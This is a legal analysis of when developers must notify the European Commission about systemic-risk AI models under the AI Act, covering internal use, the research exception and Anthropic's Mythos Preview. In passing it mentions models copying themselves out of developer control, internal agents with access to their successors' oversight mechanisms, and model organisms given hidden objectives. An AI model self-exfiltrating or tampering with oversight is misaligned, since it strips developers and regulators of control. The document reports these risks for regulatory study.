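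Another argument is that if the rules are meant to monitor dangerous models, a company's plan not to release one seems a poor reason to exempt it. Lee and Chaudhry quote the list of dangers in recital 110, which includes models that copy themselves or train other models. A model could do either without having any customers. Someone could also steal an unreleased model, and the European Commission counts the theft or self-exfiltration of a model's parameters (when the model copies itself out of the developer's control) as a serious incident that providers must report.

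The position of the "always" sentence weakens the argument from recital 97. It comes between a sentence that exempts models in certain purely internal uses and one that excludes models used only for research and development. The most natural reading is that systemic-risk models do not get the internal-use exemption. The research exclusion still applies, because it determines what counts as a general-purpose AI model. The "relevant obligations" are presumably those that already apply under the articles.

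Even a clearer recital could not justify the blanket reading by itself. Pistillo, discussing a different recital, cites a line of judgments, including *Nilsson* (C-162/97), against using a recital to depart from the provisions of the act it introduces. The blanket reading would depart widely from the AI Act's provisions. It would leave the reference to the market in Article 3(3) and the limit in Article 2(1)(a) without effect for these models, and it would leave the exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) with almost no effect.

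It would also remove the need for a link to the Union. An American company that trained a model in Texas for its own staff there, and supplied nothing to anyone in the Union, would have to notify the Commission. The definition of systemic risk does not suggest that the duty reaches this far, since it requires a significant impact on the Union market and effects that can spread "across the value chain".

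The FAQ's phrase "when developing" is the only Commission wording that gives the blanket reading any support, and the Guidelines do not adopt it. The blanket reading is legally the weakest of the three, although it would give the Commission the most information about the models that recital 110 describes.

### How the readings apply to three developers

Suppose three companies each decide on 1 March to carry out a training run the size of Run A, starting on 1 April. The first has always meant to sell the model in the Union from October. The second wants the model only for its own research and never means to release it. The third plans to decide after testing, and on 10 July it chooses to release the model in October.

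| Developer | Release reading | Intent reading | Blanket reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always meant to release | On release in October | By 15 March | By 15 March |
| Never meant to release | No duty | No duty | By 15 March |
| Undecided until 10 July | On release in October | By 24 July at the latest, possibly by 15 March | By 15 March |

The two "no duty" entries assume that the company's internal use does not itself amount to placing the model on the market.

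For a company that always meant to release its model, notifying by 15 March, as the Commission expects, is the easy choice. The company could refuse and argue in court that the duty begins only at release, but it would risk a fine just to delay by seven months a notification it will have to send anyway. If it later drops the release, it faces the separate problem of having notified a model that will never reach the market.

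The choice of reading matters most to a company that never meant to release its model. It has no duty under the reading that the Commission's wording favours, but it must be sure that nothing it plans to release counts as the same model. The Commission would regard a version fine-tuned for customer service as the same model, so a company that sold that version would be placing the model on the market, even if it kept the original in-house. Under the intent reading, a company that planned to sell such a version would have to notify.

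Distillation is less clear. Suppose the company uses the model from Run A only to generate training text for a smaller model, which it trains in Run B and sells. The smaller model has its own pre-training run, and the Commission does not count the Run A model's training compute toward the smaller model's total, which suggests that the two are separate models. If so, the company intends to release only the smaller model, and the intent reading does not cover the Run A model.

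If the intent reading takes "with a view to placing" to mean a settled decision, the undecided company has no duty to notify until it decides on 10 July. The model crossed the threshold long before then, so the company cannot notify within two weeks of the crossing. One solution would be to follow the 2025 transition, when the Commission counted the two weeks from the date the duty took effect for models that had already crossed the threshold. The undecided company would then have two weeks from its decision, until 24 July.

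But a company can train a model with a view to releasing it before making a final decision, and few developers commit to a release until they have seen how the model performs. If only a final decision counted, almost any company could postpone notification until shortly before launch, and the AI Office would lose most of the early notice that recital 112 is meant to secure. The Guidelines already use a less demanding standard, "reasonably likely", for compute. If that standard also applied to release, a company that thought a release more likely than not would have to notify by 15 March. The Commission has not extended the standard to release, but doing so would be a sensible way to close the gap.

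### How to prove an intention to release

Under the intent reading, two companies could train identical models and only one would have to notify, because the duty would depend on whether each company planned to release its model. Outsiders rarely see such plans, and companies can change them.

EU product law often infers what a business intends from outward signs. The Blue Guide assesses whether an online shop targets customers in the Union by where it delivers, which languages it uses and how customers can pay. Being able to open the website from the Union is not enough. The guide relies on the manufacturer's information, or on the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, to establish what a product is for.

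Similar evidence would exist for a model. A company that intends to release one usually leaves traces before training begins, such as a revenue forecast in the budget, a launch date in a product plan, a promise to investors or an advance order from a customer. An advance order does not place the model on the market, but it is hard to explain if the company never meant to supply the model. Appointing an authorised representative in the Union would also suggest an intention to release, at least for a company with no other models there. Reserving enough computing capacity to serve millions of users would suggest the same, since in-house researchers would hardly need that much.

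Past conduct is weaker evidence. If a company has released each of its last five large models, it is reasonable to expect it to release the next, but that model may be the first it considers too dangerous or too valuable to sell. The plan must also include release in the Union. A company might intend to launch in the United States and enter Europe later or not at all, and the outward signs of a commercial launch would be much the same.

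The absence of an intention is harder to prove. Under the Guidelines, a declaration is enough in one related situation, where a developer supplies a model outside the Union and a customer builds it into a product for the Union market. The developer is not the provider if it has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". A company training a model for itself could record a similar exclusion. However, it could reverse that decision whenever it likes, whereas a customer has to take account of a supplier's exclusion. The record would be stronger evidence if the company's budget and product plan were consistent with it.

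The Guidelines do not specify who must prove whether a company intends to release a model. A provider bears the burden of evidence when it contests the presumption that a model above the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, but there is no corresponding presumption that a company training such a model intends to release it. To fine a company for failing to notify, the Commission would presumably have to show that the company planned a release, using documents mostly in the company's possession.

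This gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague, or at least unwritten. A company that really is undecided has a safer option, because the AI Office encourages informal cooperation during training. It could tell the Office in March that it has not decided whether to release the model, explain what the decision depends on, and ask whether the Office expects a notification now. If it later decides to release the model, it will have a dated record of its plans from before training began.

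## When use inside the company counts as placing on the market

On the intent reading, a company that never intends to release the model from Run A has no duty to notify unless its own use of the model counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission considers that some internal use does. In the last of the nine examples of placing on the market in its Guidelines, a company uses a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect people's rights in the Union.

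The ninth example also affects the deadline. If this kind of internal use places a model on the market, a company that planned such use before training began is training the model with a view to placing it on the market. It would then have to notify by 15 March, like a company planning a public launch.

### How companies use unreleased models

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Stix and colleagues on which Pistillo draws, defines "internal deployment" as making an AI system available only within the developer's own organisation. The system may be used this way for a few weeks before launch or for its whole life. Its work can range from helping the legal or personnel department to researching the next model, and the company may assign it single tasks or let it run long projects with little supervision. A model that automates research may need permission to read and change its successors'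 weights and training, and even the mechanisms for overseeing them.

Company documents from 2026 that Pistillo cites suggest that such use is routine. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on", and made substantial internal use of Opus 4.7 before releasing it. OpenAI mentioned using a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 internally. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

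Internal use of a model can also directly improve a company's products. Google built a coding agent called AlphaEvolve on its Gemini models and used it to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of the Gemini models.

California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The AI Act has no such provision, so any duty for models used only internally must come from its general definitions and recital 97.

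### Essential processes and people's rights

The Commission's ninth example is based on a sentence in recital 97 that lifts the obligations for models when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes". The exemption applies only if those processes are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

The Commission has used this exemption to infer a rule about what counts as placing on the market. The inference has a gap because a model that doesn't qualify for the exemption could still be outside the Act for another reason, such as never having been supplied in the Union. The Commission's FAQ repeats the rule without addressing this gap.

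Neither the recital nor the Guidelines define "essential", and the Guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. Under a strict reading, a process is essential only if the company could not provide the product without it. Under a practical reading, a process is essential if the company relies on it to provide the product as it now does. If a company uses the Run A model to screen every request to its public chatbot for dangerous content, and would not run the chatbot without that screening, the process is essential under both readings. Summarising the minutes of staff meetings would not be essential under either reading.

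The condition about rights does not depend on any product. A company that uses its model to rank job applicants in Dublin, or to decide which users' accounts to suspend, affects people's rights even if it could easily do the work another way. It is unclear how far this condition extends. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so one could argue that any use involving a name and an email address affects rights. That reading would leave almost nothing of the exemption, so it seems more likely that the effect on a person must be more than incidental.

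In its Guidelines, the Commission added the words "in the Union" to the recital's sentence. The words follow the part about people's rights, and it is uncertain whether they also limit the part about products and services. They probably should, because Article 2(1)(a) covers only models placed on the market in the Union. If they do, a process that is essential only to a service sold in Brazil would not count.

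For a model above the compute threshold, the two conditions may not matter, because the "always" sentence in recital 97 probably denies systemic-risk models this exemption. But losing the exemption does not place the model on the market, so the model would have to come under the Act some other way. Pistillo offers two arguments for how it might.

### A model built into an internal AI system

The argument that Pistillo finds more persuasive depends on the Act's distinction between models and AI systems. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, access to files and permission to run programs. The Act applies to a system when someone sells it or puts it into service. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its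 own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

Suppose the company behind Run A connects its finished model to its code repository and gives the resulting coding agent to engineers in Munich. The company has then supplied an AI system for its own use in the Union, for the system's intended purpose. On this argument, the model is on the Union market even though no customer has ever had access to it.

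A model would avoid counting as placed on the market only if the company never built it into such a system. Pistillo expects few such models, because a model needs tools and permissions to be useful for most internal work.

Under this argument, it is hard to tell when a model is placed on the market. A company that is only checking whether its coding agent works has arguably not yet put it into service for its intended purpose. But Anthropic described its early snapshots of Opus 4.6 as for "provisional internal use and evaluation", which covers both use and testing. If the first real use counts, a model could be placed on the market while it is still being trained.

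One objection is that Article 2(1)(a) refers to putting into service only for AI systems, not for models, and the omission could be deliberate. Pistillo speculates that the legislators may have seen no need to include models, because a model in use is normally part of a system.

Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models, together with the systems that contain them, would distort enforcement. The Act would then cover an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most powerful model. This is a good argument against excluding both the models and the systems, but a weaker one against excluding only the models. In that case, the rules for AI systems would still apply to the coding agent in Munich, but the duties for models, including notification, would not apply. Pistillo notes that the legislators may have accepted this, because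 another commentary describes the duties for models as a "light" version of those for systems.

The more serious difficulty is that the argument's decisive step comes from a recital. Pistillo cites the 1989 judgment *Casa Fleischhandels*, which says a recital may help interpret a legal rule. But under *Nilsson*, a recital cannot justify departing from the Act's provisions, so the argument depends on whether recital 97 explains Article 3(9) or adds to it. Article 3(10) refers to supply for use "on the Union market", and an engineer who receives a tool from an employer is not obviously on a market. However, recital 97 deals with this exact situation, and the Commission has copied its sentence into the Guidelines. A company can therefore expect the Commission to apply the recital, even if a court might not.

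### A wider meaning of "placing on the market"

Pistillo's other argument, which applies even without an AI system, depends on the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity" in Article 3(10). The Act does not define this phrase. The Blue Guide explains commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines the phrase to include use in the trader's own business. If the same meaning applied here, a company would place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff in the Union for business purposes. Pistillo finds support for this in the Commission's ninth example.

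Pistillo doubts that this reading will prevail, because it strains the natural meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Act seems to distinguish the two, since Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union" and Article 3(10) to use "on the Union market". The comparison with the deforestation regulation can also support the opposite reading, because that regulation expressly mentions a trader's own business, which suggests that EU legislators spell out own use when they want to cover it. The Blue Guide's exclusion of products made for own use supports it too.

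The Commission's example is narrower than either of Pistillo's arguments. A model that only summarises meeting notes for staff in Munich would be on the market under both arguments but does not fit the example. The company behind Run A would therefore have some protection if it kept the model away from its products and from decisions about people. That protection is limited because the nine examples are illustrative and the Guidelines also adopt the recital's rule on internal systems.

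### The exception for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development, even if the Act would otherwise cover them. Much of what AI companies do with unreleased models is research, so a broad reading of this exemption would exclude many of those models from the Act.

Pistillo reads the scientific research exception narrowly. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that it covers only models made for research and used for nothing else. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt from the Act only until the resulting system or model is placed on the market or put into service. An in-house agent that improves the company's next commercial model does product-oriented work, so it would not qualify for the scientific research exception.

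The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research may involve a pilot plant or full-scale production. This suggests classifying AI research by its scale and purpose. Pistillo's examples of scientific research include "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a flaw, such as a hidden objective, to study it. Another example is a set of small models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, to make their internal workings easier to follow. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

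By scale, a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP looks more like full production than a laboratory experiment. But Pistillo concedes that scale may be a poor guide. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific. The EU's data protection law also describes scientific research broadly, including privately funded research and technological development, without mentioning size. Purpose is a better guide but is also imperfect, because a training method that a company discovers in basic research may end up in its next product. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the Act does not account for how AI researchers work.

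The word "specifically" matters most to a company that trains a model for sale, finds it too dangerous to release and keeps it only for safety research. The exception does not cover the model, even if its later use is scientific, because the company did not develop it specifically for research. Recital 109 is broader, since it mentions people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, but Pistillo rejects that wording as a departure from the Article. It is an open question whether the company could instead rely on a research-only system built around the model, since Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models.

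A company in that position has other defences. Safety research that never feeds into a product is not an essential process and need not affect anyone's rights, so it does not fit the Commission's ninth example. If the model has no other use, the research exclusion in Article 3(63) may also apply. These defences weaken if the safety team also uses the model to check new products before launch or monitor products already on sale.

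### A model that writes the company's code

Suppose the company behind Run A sells an older chatbot in the Union, and its engineers use the new model to write and repair the chatbot's software. Under a strict reading of "essential", the model is not essential, because the engineers could do the work themselves, as they did before. But almost no process would be essential under that reading, since people can usually do a machine's work if they have enough time.

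On the practical meaning, the model becomes essential once the company depends on it. Useful evidence would be the share of changes the model writes, whether the company could keep to its release schedule without it, and whether it repairs the live service when no engineer is on duty. This meaning is closer to how companies work, but dependence grows gradually, so there is no clear day when the model is placed on the market. A company that plans before training to have the model do most of its programming would be unwise to rely on the strict meaning. If any engineers work in the Union, the argument about internal systems would also apply, whether or not the work is essential.

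### A model used to train another model

If a company uses the Run A model only to help train a smaller model that it sells, the Run A model could be on the market either because it counts as the same model as the smaller one or because of how the company uses it.

The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so whether the smaller model counts as the Run A model depends on how the company makes it. If the company removes parts of the Run A model and trains the rest to imitate the original, the smaller model comes from the same pre-training run, and selling it places the Run A model on the market. If the company instead starts Run B with fresh parameters and takes only text from the Run A model, the two models are apparently separate.

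Even if the parent is a separate model, generating training text may be an internal process essential to the smaller one. In Run B, the company kept 100 billion tokens of the parent's text, which made up 1% of the smaller model's 10 trillion training tokens. It would be hard to call the parent essential to the product when it supplied such a small share. The argument that it is essential is much stronger if the smaller model learned everything from the parent's answers.

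But the company could argue that the parent helped to *develop* the product, while the recital concerns processes essential for *providing* it. Once training ends, the company could delete the parent and keep selling the smaller model, whereas a model that screens customers' requests has to run for as long as the service does. The wording favours the company. If its argument is right, a company can build a range of products from an in-house model that never counts as being on the market. The Commission would have a strong reason to resist that result, but it has not published a view on this case.

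### Staff outside the Union

A company that lets only its staff in California use the model has a good answer to the argument about internal systems, because Article 3(11) requires own use in the Union. Pistillo's wider meaning of "placing on the market" also requires a supply on the Union market. One engineer logging in remotely from Lisbon might be enough to undo this position, though Pistillo considers it unclear how either phrase will be interpreted.

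Article 2(1)(c) also covers companies outside the Union when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". In Pistillo's example, a foreign developer runs a research agent abroad and shares the results with its staff in the Union. That would bring the agent within the Act as an AI system, but it would not obviously place the model on the market, because recital 97's condition is that the company puts the system into service or makes it available on the market, and the output rule does not mention models.

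The ninth example poses a greater risk to such a company because it describes what a process does, regardless of where it takes place. If the model screens requests from customers in France while running on servers in Oregon, overseen by staff in San Francisco, the process is essential to a service in the Union. The Commission could treat the model as being on the market, but the company could reply that Article 3(10) requires a model to be supplied in the Union and that it has supplied this one to nobody there. Of all the cases here, this is where the Commission's example goes furthest beyond the Act's definitions.

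### Sharing a model with selected organisations

Companies also share unreleased models with chosen partners, which is no longer purely internal use. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) do not require a launch to the general public. One of the European Commission's nine examples is a model copied onto a customer's own infrastructure. The Commission's Guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market when its developer first makes it available to another company on the Union market that will build on it. A company that gives one bank in Frankfurt its model for commercial use has probably placed it on the market, even if the bank does not pay.

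If the partner is outside the Union, the developer may still become a provider unless it has clearly excluded the Union market. Suppose an American developer supplies its model to an American software firm, which builds it into an email program and sells the program in the Union. Without an exclusion, the Guidelines treat the model as being on the Union market from the day the program enters that market. The exclusion must cover building the model into systems intended for the Union. If the software firm sells the program in the Union despite such an exclusion, the firm becomes the provider of the model.

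The Guidelines do not prescribe a form for the exclusion. A contractual ban would be the natural choice, and blocking access from the Union would support it. The software firm would have good reason to respect the ban, since it would otherwise take on the duties for a systemic-risk model whose training it did not carry out and may know little about.

The exclusion covers only what the developer's customers do. It would not help a developer whose own staff in Munich use the model or whose own service in the Union depends on it.

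### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and to 40 organisations it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model but the EU's authorities had not, which prompted a debate about whether the AI Act applied to it.

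Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because the model was not on the market. The Decoder replied that internal use can count as placing on the market under the Guidelines. The Commission avoided the legal question. On 17 April it described Anthropic's cybersecurity models as not yet available in the EU (RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, added that the Code obliged Anthropic to address risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". In early May, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said the Commission was still assessing the implications under EU law (Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026)).

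Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, spoke to members of the European Parliament on 6 May about what Anthropic should do "if and when" it released Mythos to the general public. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, also quotes Regnier's promise that the Commission would obtain access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. The Commission evidently expected to have some authority over the model, but it did not say whether it considered Mythos to be on the Union market. Anthropic does not seem to have said either. White's article on a staff member's testimony to the Parliament in July, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, reports nothing from the company on the point.

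Under the definitions, Mythos was on the Union market in April if anyone was using it there in the course of a commercial activity, however few users it had. The partners named then were American, but several have large operations in the Union, and a security team using it in Dublin would have been enough. By July, Glasswing had expanded to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. White does not name the countries, but the expansion made it much more likely that at least one organisation was using the model in the Union.

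*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an April analysis by the law firm CMS, suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the firm thought Glasswing probably did not count as such testing. That view became harder to defend after participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month, because they were using Mythos to protect software, not just helping Anthropic to test it.

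CMS also asks whether the Act would apply if someone used a model that was blocked in the Union to attack computers there. The rule on output used in the Union might cover the AI system, but the attack would not clearly put the model on the market, for the same reasons that apply to a research agent abroad. Similarly, a partner that uses Mythos to repair a program and then sells the program in the Union would not clearly put the model on the market, because the program contains the repair but not the model.

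The EU itself gained access slowly. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing. A month later, after an American export ban, the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). By September, ENISA was testing a newer model, Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

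It is doubtful that giving a model to a public agency for testing counts as supply in the course of a commercial activity. If it did, a company would have a reason to refuse a regulator's request to see an unreleased model. But the agency's access is harder to distinguish from that of business partners when the company admits both to the same programme.

The release of Fable 5 may also have placed Mythos 5 on the Union market. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, days before an American order led it to temporarily disable both models. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with guardrails, while IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* describes it as a "Mythos-class model" with added safeguards. If both came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission would regard them as one model, and releasing Fable 5 in the Union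 would have placed Mythos 5 on the market too. If Anthropic trained Fable 5 separately, the legal position of Mythos 5 would depend on how the company and its partners used it.

The uncertainty gives companies a reason to keep their strongest models out of the Union. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* argues that leaving Europe out was rational, partly because placing Mythos on the European market would have exposed Anthropic to strict scrutiny. On the intent reading, however, keeping a model out for a few months would do little to avoid the duty to notify. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, describes the preview as a chance to repair software before wide-scale deployment. If Anthropic already intended such a deployment before training, and meant it to include the Union, its duty to notify began then, whatever the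 status of Project Glasswing.

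## Filing the notification

If the duty covers a company's model, the company must file the notification within two weeks of the date the model meets the requirement, usually by passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or the date it becomes known that it will. For a planned large run, the second date is earlier, so it sets the deadline.

The Article requires a company to notify "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest. A company that has finished its estimate and has nothing left to check should therefore not wait until the fourteenth day.

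### When the two weeks start

The Guidelines tie the deadline to the compute estimate that the European Commission expects providers to make before the large pre-training run. Suppose the company behind Run A, which intends to sell the model in the Union, finishes its estimate on 1 February 2027 and plans to start training on 1 March. It must notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before training starts and four weeks before the run passes 10^25 FLOP.

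Many companies will have less time before training. If developers typically know one to three weeks ahead that a run will cross the threshold, as Erben and colleagues suggest, their deadlines will fall between a week before training starts and a week after. A company could try to gain time by delaying its estimate until the last day, but the Article refers to what is known, not to a finished calculation. The date on a hardware contract could show that the company knew earlier.

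The Article does not specify whose knowledge starts the notification period. In a large company, the engineers who plan the run may know weeks before the lawyers who file the notification. Nothing in the Guidelines lets a company count from when its lawyers find out, so it should count from when its engineers knew.

The deadline comes later for a run whose planned compute starts below the threshold and later rises above it. If the company behind Run B decided on the synthetic data and reinforcement learning only halfway through pre-training, the two weeks would start on the day of that decision.

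If total training compute rises without anyone deciding to raise it, the two-week notification period starts when the model crosses the threshold, even if the company doesn't know it has. A company that noticed a month later would already have missed the deadline, which is a good reason to follow the Commission's advice and monitor compute closely during training.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft Guidelines with the final text, reports that the draft did not cover notification in any detail. The final version states explicitly that notification can be due before training ends, and therefore before release. Orrick also notes that the Commission had promised to clarify how providers' obligations apply during development, but that the Guidelines contain no significant explanation. A company can therefore work out its filing date fairly precisely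 but still be unsure whether the duty covers a model it may never release.

### What the company sends

Under Article 52(1), the notification must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the requirement. The European Commission asks in particular for two things:

- the amount of compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25;
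- a description of how the provider estimated that amount, including any approximations it made because it lacked precise information.

The notification for Run A might take a page. The company would report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, explain that it used the architecture-based method, and perhaps add the hardware-based result as a check. It is unclear whether the company must also disclose the parameter and token counts behind the figure. The Guidelines strongly advise providers to include such details when they contest the classification, which suggests that an uncontested notification can be shorter.

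Rounding to two significant figures can make an estimate just above the threshold appear equal to it. The company would report Run B's estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP as 1.0 × 10^25, but the presumption applies only above 10^25. The company should therefore compare the unrounded estimate with the threshold and mention the rounding difference when it describes its method.

The reported figure can be well below 10^25 FLOP if the company has modified someone else's systemic-risk model, because the duty then depends on the compute used for the modification. If the company does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the usual test with a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP. A modification that took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed that threshold.

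Neither the Guidelines nor the Commission's instructions for submitting documents call for a planned release date or provide for a model that the company does not intend to release. This gap is surprising if the purpose is to help the AI Office anticipate which new models will be placed on the market, because the Office would learn a model's size but not when to expect it. The words "in particular" in the Guidelines show that their list of information is not complete, and the AI Office may ask for more in its guidance to companies that contact it. A company that has not decided whether to release its model can still say so in the notification, so that the Office does not assume a launch.

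The Commission has published templates for other purposes that a company could mistake for a notification form. The submission instructions refer to a template and an explanatory notice, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is for the summary of training data that providers must publish. A template the Commission issued in November 2025 is for reporting serious incidents (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025)).

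The notification may also include arguments that the model presents no systemic risks. The European Commission may consider information that the provider supplies later, as it becomes available. However, the Guidelines do not specify whether a company must correct its compute estimate if the run turns out larger than planned. A final total of 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Run A would still be within 30% of the reported estimate, but 6 × 10^25 FLOP would not. In the second case, the company would be wise to send the new figure even without an express duty to do so.

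### EU SEND and the authorised representative

When the duty took effect in August 2025, the European Commission told providers to contact the AI Office at a dedicated email address. It now requires them to submit documents through EU SEND, a platform meant to ensure that they stay confidential, arrive unaltered and come from the stated sender. Providers also use it for serious-incident reports, requests for reassessment and the safety documents that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office.

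The instructions for EU SEND describe notifications as "pursuant to Art 51(2) and 52(2)", although the duty to notify is in Article 52(1). This looks like a slip, but Article 52(2) covers arguments against classification, so the reference does indicate that those arguments go through the same platform. Article 52 does not prescribe a channel, so a notification by email might still satisfy the Act, though a company would gain nothing by testing this.

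Either the provider or its authorised representative can submit the documents. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative to verify that it complies with its obligations, hold copies of the documentation, and deal with the AI Office and national authorities.

The provider does not need a representative until it is about to place a model on the market, which may be months after the notification is due. If the company behind Run A is Californian, has no other models in the Union and plans to release this one in October 2027, it can file by itself in February and appoint a representative in the summer. If it abandons the release, it may never need one, and the Commission would have no representative in the Union to answer further questions about the notification.

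A company that already sells models in the Union should have a representative in place. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these requests show the Office expects providers to have checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria and appointed a representative. Mätzler is a lawyer at a firm that acts as a representative for AI providers, so has seen the Office's approach first-hand but also has a commercial interest in such appointments.

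### One notification for each pre-training run

During Run A, the company will save many intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints. It may later turn the finished model into a chatbot, a coding assistant and a version for its own staff, and release the first two under different names. The Commission considers all of these to be one model. The duty in Article 52(1) applies per model, so the February notification covers them all.

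The European Commission explains that developers often make small changes to a model after release, and sometimes larger ones that they market under a new name. It finds it hard, for now, to say which changes create a new model, so it has chosen a rule that gives companies legal certainty. According to Orrick, a developer that modified its own model could have created a new one under the draft Guidelines, but never does under the final text.

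A company needs to notify again if it starts another large pre-training run from scratch and the new model will cross the threshold. It is less clear whether it needs to do so when it merges the weights of two models from separate runs, because the merged model derives from both. If the company has already notified both, it could tell the AI Office about the merger and refer to the two earlier notifications.

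The rule also makes the calculation harder for models near the threshold. Suppose a pre-training run takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company then uses 0.8 × 10^24 to turn the model into a chatbot and, separately, 0.7 × 10^24 to turn it into a coding assistant. Each product is below the threshold, at 9.8 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^24. The Guidelines do not settle whether the company must notify. If both products are the same model and the company must add up all the training compute, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and it must notify. But the Commission's general rule counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and neither product benefited from the other's training.

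For models that companies keep in-house, the main effect is that the Commission may learn less. After notifying Run A, the company could use another 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to build a much stronger version for its own researchers. It would not have to send a second notification under Article 52, so the February notification would still describe a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the total compute had nearly doubled. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks last for the model's whole lifecycle, so in the Commission's view they would cover the stronger version too, once they applied to the model.

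### Models from before August 2025

The deadline for a model that already existed or was in preparation when the duty took effect depends on its position on 2 August 2025:

| Position on 2 August 2025 | Notification due |
|---|---|
| Already on the Union market | By 2 August 2027 |
| Trained, in training or planned, with a view to later release | By 16 August 2025 |
| Trained for the company's own use, with no plan to release it | No date in the Guidelines |

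The European Commission offered little leniency to companies in the middle row. In its FAQ, it calls notification "straightforward", in contrast to more complex duties that some providers might not be able to meet fully at first. It expected notifications "without any further delay".

On the intent reading, a company in the last row has nothing to notify unless it later decides to release the model.

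Under the one-model rule, the transitional period in the first row also covers later versions of a model. If a company released a model in May 2025 and gives a further-trained version a new name in December 2026, that version is still part of the older model, and the company has until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission accepts that the transitional period may cover a "release" made now. It adds that outsiders may need non-public details of the training process to tell whether a release is a new model. The same logic applies to a version that never left the company, as long as another version from the same pre-training run was on the Union market before 2 August 2025.

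A company could also use the Commission's broad view of internal use to argue that it has more time to notify. Suppose that since the spring of 2025 it has used an otherwise unreleased model to screen requests to its chatbot in the Union. If that use placed the model on the market, it did so before August 2025, and the company has until August 2027 to notify. The Commission would find this argument hard to reject without narrowing its own example.

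### Mistakes that delay or prevent a notification

A company that waits until training ends, so that it knows exactly how much compute it has used, would notify too late. Run A would finish on about 22 April 2027, and if the company then took two weeks to file, it would notify on 6 May, 80 days late. Waiting only until the run passes 10^25 FLOP, on 15 March, would still make the notification up to six weeks late. Uncertainty about the final total does not justify waiting, because the 30% margin of error already allows for it.

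A company that counts only pre-training may fail to file a required notification. This would happen with Run B, which crosses the threshold only because of its synthetic data and reinforcement learning. For a much larger run, the same mistake only makes the reported figure too low. The 30% margin may cover the difference, but the estimate has to reflect the provider's best judgement, so it cannot leave out training the provider has already planned.

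A company that treats each checkpoint as a new model might notify the AI Office too often or fail to notify it when required. It might send a series of unnecessary notifications about Run A, which would be harmless apart from the confusion. More seriously, it might restart its count of training compute with each version. If a company trained a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, added 2.0 × 10^24 a year later and called the result version 2, it might count only the later training and decide that version 2 was far below the threshold. In the Commission's view, the company has one model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and should have notified within two weeks of deciding on the extra training.

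### How many notifications the Commission has received

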